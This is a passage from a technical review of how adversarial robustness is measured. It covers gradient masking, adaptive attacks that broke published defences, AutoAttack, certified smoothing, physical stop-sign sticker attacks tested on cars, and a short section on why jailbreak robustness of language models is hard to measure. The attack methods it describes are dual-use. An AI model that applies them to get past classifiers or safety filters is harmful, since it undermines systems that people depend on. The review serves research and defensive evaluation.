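| Shortcuts tied to supervised learning | Patterns that help mainly when labels guide training | Not about labelling, but it overstated what the network had learned for other purposes |
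| Superficial patterns and distribution shift | Patterns that hold only in the source of the data | Yes, for any use in which the pictures come from elsewhere |
| Superposition | Stored features overlap and interfere | Perhaps not about which features the network had learned, but it hid how easily they interfere |

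## How worst-case accuracy is measured

Crawford and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, meaning that their attack failed on 61.6% of the test pictures. The network may still mislabel versions of those pictures, altered within the permitted limits, that the attack did not find. Standard accuracy does not have this problem, because running the network once on an unaltered picture shows how it labels that picture.

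### Sampling error and search error

On any set of test pictures,

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{robust accuracy} + \text{share of pictures whose errors the attack missed}.$$

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the pictures tested, as Salvatore and colleagues note of their own measurements, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Nobody can calculate how often this happens without solving the problem that the attack was meant to solve. Testing more pictures reduces sampling error but not this search error.

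A tester can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting a picture as robust only if all of them fail on it. If two attacks each break half the pictures, the measured accuracy is 50% when they break the same ones and 0% when they break different ones. A longer search also tightens the bound. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, but 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

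An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can make a much bigger difference. Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow through it. The developers therefore built their own multi-step attack, used it for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and reported 80% accuracy under that attack at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested the defence in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

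| Attack on the thermometer network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| The developers' own multi-step attack | 80% |
| Adversarial examples made for a different network | 67% |
| Adaptive attack by Athalye and colleagues | 30% |

The adaptive attack ran the network unchanged but computed the gradient as if the encoding's jumps were a smooth ramp. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to inputs that the network misclassifies. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 47% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, so the encoding had reduced robustness, although it had seemed to add about 30 points.

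### Detectors tested on the wrong attacks

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had run a similar exercise the year before, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Many researchers had by then given up on labelling adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about it. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as digits.

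One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner tested added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it on altered digits. The retrained classifier caught 98.5% of new adversarial digits made to fool the original one. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average length of the change to a digit rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

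The 98.5% was measured correctly, but it is not the model's worst-case accuracy. A fixed collection of adversarial examples is a sample from one source, so a score on it is another average-case accuracy.

### Masked gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they fail if the gradient is zero or misleading, even when the model misclassifies nearby inputs. This measurement error, called gradient masking, makes the model's worst-case accuracy look higher than it is.

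Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an especially clear case. Take a network with two labels, whose scores are *z* for the right label and *z′* for the wrong one. The gradient of the usual loss is

$$p'\,(\nabla z' - \nabla z),$$

where *p′* is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. If the right label leads by 2 points, *p′* is about 12%. Now multiply both scores by 100. The network still gives the same label to every possible picture, so its robust accuracy is exactly what it was. But the lead is now 200 points, *p′* is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient vanishes and the attack never leaves its starting point. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in nearly this state. Simply dividing its scores by a constant made the standard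 attack far more effective.

Nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, were claimed without proof to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of them relied on masking. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Some of these defences contained steps with no usable gradient, like the thermometer code. Others made random changes to the picture or the network, so a gradient computed for one random draw helped little with the next. Attackers got around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. One defence resized and padded each picture at random, and its developers had dismissed an attack on the full range of random choices as "computationally impossible", but such an attack succeeded on every picture.

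Masking leaves traces that a tester can check for without knowing the true robust accuracy. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without. Random sampling shouldn't find errors that a gradient search has missed. A larger budget should make an attack more successful, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, since the attacker can then replace the whole picture. The thermometer results had failed one of these checks in the developers' own paper, where examples made for a different network caused more errors than the attack with full access.

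### Thirteen more defences

Researchers took the criticism seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got around all of them.

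"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen published defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often published defences fail. Still, each defence had passed peer review, and almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. None of the successful attacks needed a new technique. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

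One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Very small changes to a picture then change which outputs are kept, and the loss jumps so much that its gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps.

Another defence rejected any picture whose label was unusually sensitive to random noise. It detected the known attacks because they either stopped just past the boundary between classes, where noise easily changes the label, or pushed the network to abnormal confidence. To avoid detection, the team altered each picture until the network's scores for it resembled those for an ordinary picture of another class.

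| Defence | Developers' result | Left after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% accuracy | 0.0% |
| Cleaning up the picture before classifying it (ImageNet) | over 60% accuracy | 0% |
| Moving the picture towards a more probable one (CIFAR-10) | 46% accuracy | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Rejecting pictures that are sensitive to noise (CIFAR-10) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

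Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published tests of the noise-based detector, so tests can pass the checks for masking even if the attack they use is weak. They suspect that developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without asking what would beat the new one.

Another, more general reason is probably that developers have little incentive to look for mistakes in attacks on their own defences. A mistake in an ordinary accuracy test often lowers the score, so the developer looks for it, but a mistake in an attack, such as too few steps or an unsuitable loss, makes the defence look better. A defence's robust accuracy was therefore poor evidence when it came only from the people who had proposed the defence, even if they were honest. It became better evidence once someone who wanted to break the defence had tried and failed.

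### What survived

Adversarial training has held up best under hostile testing. The two ICLR defences that didn't mask gradients were both versions of it, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had reported. Mądry and colleagues had published their code and invited others to attack their networks.

The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that when larger alterations were allowed, networks trained on one-step attacks learned to handle the narrow set of alterations that one step produces but had no robustness against attacks with many steps. Small networks trained on strong attacks sometimes assigned the same label to every picture. The thermometer and k-winners-take-all networks were also trained adversarially, but on attacks that were too weak, and both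 ended up less robust than adversarial training alone would have made them.

To make testing less dependent on the tester's skill, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when the network's scores are all multiplied by a positive constant. The third attack also uses gradients, but the fourth uses only the network's outputs, so gradient masking can't stop it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and for thirteen models it was lower by more than 10%. The developers of some of these models had tried to follow published guidelines for testing. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new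 defence.

AutoAttack is the standard test on RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which Bunzel took 186 robust models. A fixed test can lead developers to build defences that beat only that test, much as they might overfit a reused test set. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. Its organisers argue that a standard suite is mostly accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of models it admits. Tramèr and colleagues hold that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The two positions are compatible if the restrictions exclude the designs on which standard attacks fail, but then leaderboard scores are no guide to the robustness of the defences it excludes.

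### Certificates

A proof that no permitted change alters a network's answer would eliminate the search error. Randomized smoothing provides such proofs for networks of any design. The version of its guarantee that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 applies to a new classifier built from an existing network. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise of scale *σ* to each, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label.

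Suppose the network gives a label other than "cat" to a share *μ* of a cat picture's noisy copies. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance *r* can increase that share. The increase is greatest when the wrong answers all lie beyond a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it, in which case the share becomes

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + r/\sigma\big).$$

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which is true for every distance *r* less than

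$$R = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. For the majority vote, the expression gives a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the regions where the network errs.

Suppose *σ* = 0.25 and the network labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 cat "cat". By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the true share of "cat" answers is at least 97.1%, with 99.9% confidence. So *μ* is at most 2.9%, and *R* is 0.25 × 1.90, or about 0.48. No change shorter than that can alter the majority answer, even if it comes from an attack not yet invented. The method turns a worst-case question about one picture into an average-case question about its noisy copies, which sampling can answer.

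The certified distance is small. A change of length 0.48, spread evenly over the picture, moves each number by about two of its 255 steps, whereas the usual budget allows eight. Certifying the full budget at this noise level would require *μ* to be below about two in a trillion. Even if the network labelled all 10,000 copies "cat", the certified distance would be only about 0.80. More noise extends the distance but makes the copies harder to classify. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified methods could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

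Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate covering the whole perturbation budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error, and an attack on the same classifier gives an upper bound. If 40% of the pictures meet the standard for certified accuracy and the classifier still labels 55% correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on those test pictures is between 40% and 55%.

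A certificate applies to one picture, one classifier and one kind of change. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel usually changes its pixel values by much more than 0.48 in total length, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A certificate shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If a permitted change turned the cat into something else, the answer would stay the same and be wrong for at least one of the two pictures.

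### The best scores so far

When Bunzel compiled the RobustBench results in July 2026, models that Sajjad Amini and colleagues had published in 2024 led all four rankings, and no model on the leaderboard was newer.

| Pictures and budget | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the same model | Standard accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per number | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
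| CIFAR-10, length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per number | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per number | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The first figure in the table is about 30 points higher than what Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2017, and it was measured with stronger attacks. But it is still an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. AutoAttack can make the best model mislabel about a quarter of a set of small photographs that ordinary networks label almost perfectly when the images are unaltered.

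More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, and fitted their loss under attack to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and the fit put it well above zero.

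Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to design a network with 79 million weights that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, with the same amount of training computation. A larger network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. But as computation grows, the fitted curve levels off near 90%, which is roughly where the team put human accuracy on the same pictures. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This estimate is a long extrapolation, since the team's largest training run was about a billion times smaller. It also assumes the training methods of the time, and the team expects better algorithms to change it.

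They also found an error that makes robust accuracy look too low. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 altered pictures that the record network had got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Excluding those pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The panel was small, and the researchers had an interest in the result because they were judging their own network's errors. But if they are even roughly right, changes within a budget of 8/255 don't always preserve the correct label, and the score counts some reasonable answers as errors. Accuracy under attack is then an upper bound on robust accuracy as researchers define it, but not necessarily on the share of pictures for which the network gives a sensible answer.

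### Whether testing has become harder

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2025) give a bleak assessment of newer work on language models. Carlini and Tramèr had between them broken many of these defences. The paper argues that robustness to small changes in images was the easy case, and that a decade of research has still not solved it. The attacker's goal was clear, a budget limited what the attacker could do, and anyone could count the errors. With language models, the goal is often to obtain a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition, and attackers may write whatever they like.

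Worst-case accuracy is harder to measure for language models than for picture classifiers. Researchers usually count successful attacks by asking another language model to judge the answers. Some judges treat every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. The search for failures is also weaker, because gradients are much less helpful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels. People still find worse failures than automated attacks do, so a failed automated attack on a language model gives a looser upper bound on worst-case accuracy than AutoAttack gives for a picture classifier. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

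Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average than older ones, but think that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. The title of the paper's 2026 conference version goes further, stating that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". This is harder to establish than the rest of the argument. Successful attacks prove that models can still be broken, but if the tests are too unreliable to show progress, they are also too unreliable to show that there has been none. The paper more modestly recommends that researchers who want to understand robustness work on narrow, formally defined problems, where they can at least tell whether a defence has failed.

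## Which attackers and which inputs are realistic

A small perturbation budget makes errors easy to count, but many papers also defend it on security grounds, warning, for example, that someone could use invisible changes to make a self-driving car misread a road sign. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found this justification weak. In well over fifty recent papers on defences, the attacker receives a random image from the test distribution and may change it only within a small budget. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers work under these rules and couldn't find one.

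### What an attacker may supply

Most of the argument depends on the part of the threat model that specifies which inputs the attacker can supply. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases.

| What the attacker may supply | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody could tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
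| Any input that looks ordinary to people nearby | A banned visitor in disguise, passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input with a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

A pirate who streams a boxing match has no reason to hide the changes that get the video past the filter, because the viewers want the filter to fail too. They will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. A spammer who sends advertisements as images composes each one from scratch, so there is no original picture it has to resemble.

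Whether the attacker or the defender moves first also matters. If attackers have to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke might still be useful then, since those detectors failed mainly against attackers who could adapt.

Papers on defences often mention attacks on stop signs, but a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car in any light. Signs also blow down in storms, so the designers of self-driving cars must already cope with missing ones. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines could print a subtle pattern on the number plate, but a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat a human reviewer as well as the software.

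In the simplest attack in the paper, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Bunzel's comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model was wrong on 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best ordinary model on 0.5%. An attacker would therefore need about 16 attempts on average against the robust model and 200 against the ordinary one.

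Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, disagreed with the others about how much this matters and set out a different view in a separate passage. For security, the number of errors often matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The one-step attack produces a single altered version of each picture, which random sampling would essentially never hit, yet an attacker can compute it at once. Goodfellow suggested choosing between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share *q* of inputs come from an attacker, then

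$$\text{accuracy in use} = (1-q)\times\text{standard accuracy} + q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy. If the best ordinary model, with 99.5% standard accuracy, gets every attacked input wrong, the robust model is the better choice when more than about 7.3% of inputs come from an attacker who keeps to the budget. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true. For example, a spam filter does more harm by blocking an important email than by letting an advertisement through.

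### The small budget as a minimum

Defenders of the small budget can reply that it is a minimal test, since real attackers have more freedom than 8/255 and a classifier that fails within that limit will also fail against them. This reasoning is valid if the real attacker can make every change the budget allows, because robust accuracy cannot rise when the set of permitted changes grows.

That condition holds for someone who uploads image files, but not for someone who can only attach printed stickers to a sign. Stickers can't alter the background behind the sign, and a camera may blur away a change of a few brightness levels. The attacker's knowledge also matters, because a search that uses the network's weights may find an error that an attacker without them would miss.

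Passing the minimal test is also no evidence that a network would pass a wider one. By 2018, Mądry's adversarially trained digit network had withstood many attacks within the limit it was trained for, a change of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit but changed only background pixels outside a narrow margin around the digit. People could still read the digits, but the network got none of them right. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, in a median of six attempts and without access to its weights.

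A higher score within the budget is therefore weak evidence of better security against attackers who don't keep to it. According to the same paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended small changes to be a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the solutions did not seem to have carried over.

Even without a realistic attacker, a high test score doesn't establish competence, because trivial changes alter the network's answers whether or not anyone has a motive to make them. Some philosophers do think that the presence of attackers affects whether a classifier's answers amount to knowledge. The lack of a realistic attacker is a good reason to doubt claims about danger, but a much weaker reason to doubt what small changes show about how a network classifies.

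### Road signs, on paper and on the road

Researchers have tested the road-sign story more thoroughly than any other, starting with whether adversarial examples survive being printed. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet pictures to fool the Inception v3 network, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They cropped the pictures out of the photographs and gave them to the same network. The table shows the network's accuracy for changes of up to 16/255.

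| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The one-step attack worked almost as well after printing, but the attack that was most effective on digital files became the least effective. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce finer patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen pictures, so the percentages could be off by up to about ten points. The conditions also favored the attacker, who knew the network's weights, and the camera viewed the prints nearly straight on in normal indoor light.

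A car sees a sign from many distances and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that this would defeat most attacks. The main target was YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. The attacks could make very visible changes, up to 51/255 in the one-step attack. YOLO detected 65% of small printed signs from half a metre away when they were unaltered, and 29% when they were altered by a many-step attack. At 1.5 metres it detected 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect.

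The team then attached larger prints, still smaller than full size, to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a "sports ball" in two frames but identified it correctly in the rest of the video. A car that used the majority label from recent frames would have made the right decision.

The figures don't support a claim as strong as the title, though. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Moving farther from the sign didn't always weaken an attack, either. When the team used the one-step method on a separate sign classifier, detection of the altered signs fell from 47% at half a metre to 7% at 1.5 metres, while detection of unaltered ones fell from 67% to 30%. None of these attacks was designed to work at several distances, as Lu and colleagues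 recognised. They asked whether anyone could make an example that fools a network under most viewing conditions.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did so for classifiers, by building the viewing conditions into the search. They collected pictures *x*ᵢ of a stop sign from different distances and angles and in different light, added artificial variations, and looked for one pattern of stickers *δ* that worked on all of them:

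$$\min_\delta\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\| + \text{printing error}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\text{loss}\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\ \text{"speed limit 45"}\big)\Big].$$

The mask *M* keeps the changes inside a few patches shaped like graffiti, and *T*ᵢ shifts and turns the stickers to match the sign's position in each picture. The first term favours small changes, and the second favours colours that a printer can reproduce. Averaging the loss over all the pictures penalises a pattern that works from only one viewing position.

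Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested it on a network that was 91% accurate on American road signs. The network labelled the sign "speed limit 45" from all 15 fixed positions, which were up to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In video from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second network, 95.7% accurate on its own test set, gave the attackers' chosen label from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Both networks classified the sign correctly in most or all pictures without the stickers, so their test scores did not reveal this weakness.

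Eykholt and colleagues had full knowledge of both networks and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. With less careful cropping, the first network gave the attackers' chosen label about 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. A car has to locate the sign automatically. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts that sceptics replied that the stickers didn't fool leading detectors.

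In December 2017, three of the four sceptics published evidence against the reply. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented physical signs that fooled both YOLO and another standard detector, although the changes had to be large. Two years after the dispute began, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving, without access to its model.

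### Four cars on a rooftop

One fooled car doesn't show how common the weakness is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, using stickers meant to stop the car from seeing a stop sign or a 25 mph limit. They designed each attack on two publicly available detectors because the cars' own software is secret. Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

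The attacks failed completely in 28 combinations and succeeded in all three runs of the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the attacks were tested on a model they weren't designed for. Every car read every unaltered sign correctly. The tests took place on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles an hour, so they provide little evidence about performance in rain, in darkness or at ordinary traffic speeds.

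Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory protected them. They showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded to the sign, and cleared it from memory only after passing its location. Stickers that hide a sign must then work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign needs to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *k* independent moments, the chances are

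$$\text{hiding a sign: } p^k, \qquad \text{faking a sign: } 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, hiding succeeds about 35% of the time and faking almost always. Successive views of a sign aren't independent, so this only illustrates the effect. But Wang and colleagues, using their own measures, found that the success rates of some published attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less once they accounted for memory, even when the attacker knew the model.

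However, memory can't explain the pattern of results across the cars, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on stop signs, and the only car the stickers fooled did remember stop signs. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the cars' detectors, which nobody outside the companies could examine. The road tests also didn't include fake signs, which memory would make more effective.

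The 6.67% is itself an average, and an attacker doesn't have to choose a car at random. Two of the six attacks worked every time against the stop-sign reader of that one model, including the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred only 18.9% of the time in earlier tests. The alarm about stickers was exaggerated for most of the cars. Someone who knew which car to target would have had a reliable attack, although covering the sign with a bag would still have been easier.

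### What attackers have been seen to do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, argues that real attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. For a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

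They also got data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. Most of the phishing pages among these were unlike anything in the training data. The few that the researchers studied closely used tricks that had been known for decades.

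These sources would probably miss a successful adversarial example. If an attack made the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, the page would not be among the uncertain cases, and people only report incidents they have noticed. The talk ended with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, and the answer given was "We cannot prove it (yet)". Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection.

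The organisation of real systems helps to explain this. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block anyone who tries a large number of variations. Few messages reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer has to do more than fool one network and can't easily tell which change made the difference.

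Skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past an unseen detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the number of attempts alone is a poor measure of effort. Leading security conferences published 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and only three of them gave any cost in dollars.

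An attacker can search for adversarial examples without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. This is slower than following a gradient, but it still searches for the worst case, and a detector's average accuracy doesn't predict how well it will withstand the attack.

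Medical billing gives even people without technical knowledge a strong motive to alter inputs. In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues warned in *Science* that doctors and hospitals might alter the inputs to diagnostic software to get insurers to pay. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, accepted that this motive exists but pointed out that insurers want to pay as little as possible, so a doctor might alter an input to correct a wrong refusal to pay. Slee calls this a workaround and notes that it can look exactly like an attack.

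The definition of an adversarial example assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Anyone can recognize a cat in a photograph, but experts may disagree about whether a mole is cancerous. When they do, nobody can say whether an altered photograph misled the software or corrected it. Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each image to show whether anyone had tampered with it. Slee objected that this would stop workarounds as well as fraud.

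### Difficult pictures that nobody altered

If attackers are rare, a fairer test of competence might use images that are hard to classify for ordinary reasons. Gilmer and colleagues recommended excluding some kinds of image change, such as certain distortions, from training and then measuring accuracy on them. Average accuracy on a fixed set of images is easy to measure, whereas measurements of worst-case accuracy had repeatedly been wrong.

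The mildest version of this idea is to repeat the original test with new pictures. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on them. The models kept roughly the same ranking, which suggests that the new pictures were slightly harder and that developers had not simply tuned their models to the old ones. Two other test sets released that year were much harder. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from about 76% to about 39%. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and other colleagues gathered 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Another standard network got about 2% of them right.

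Scores on these tests have since risen sharply. The table compares ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with OpenAI's CLIP (2021) and Google's CoCa (2022), which were both trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
| Recht's new pictures | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 90.2% |

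Researchers usually report ImageNet-C results as an error score scaled so that AlexNet gets 100. ResNet-50 scored about 77, and Meta's DINOv2 scored about 28 in 2023.

ResNet-101 and CLIP have the same accuracy on the original ImageNet test, but CLIP scores 74 points higher on ImageNet-A. Part of the gap arises because Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures that ResNet-50 misclassified, and similar networks tend to share its mistakes. Even so, anyone using the two models on unusual photographs would immediately notice a difference that the original test did not reveal. Average accuracy on one source of pictures is therefore poor evidence of accuracy on another, even when there is no attacker.

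These tests can't replace the search for worst cases, because each is another average over a fixed collection. A model can do well on them and still be fragile. On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy remains far below the best standard accuracy. It's reasonable to rely on the tests with natural pictures when sorting holiday photographs, but filtering spam requires knowing what a determined sender could get through.

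### What the law and official standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of failure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, policing, education and employment, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings. It must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses, and the article lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate.

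A high test score is therefore not enough under this article. But it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and leaves measurement methods to be developed. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, quote the requirement to resist outsiders and comment that such resilience has been "elusive" in practice.

To be usable, any future standard has to specify which changes to an input leave the right answer the same. In an example from the survey, the two classes are the halves of a high-dimensional sphere, and nearly every point lies so close to the equator that a tiny step can change its true class. Even a perfect classifier would fail a standard that counted every nearby change of label as an error.

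The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Apostol Vassilev, Maia Hamin and three co-authors, on November 9, 2026. It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of a system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model specifies the last three. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents, which take actions of their own to carry out tasks, and should inform later standards and practical guides. NIST is accepting comments until December 18, 2026.

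## Whether people would pass the same test

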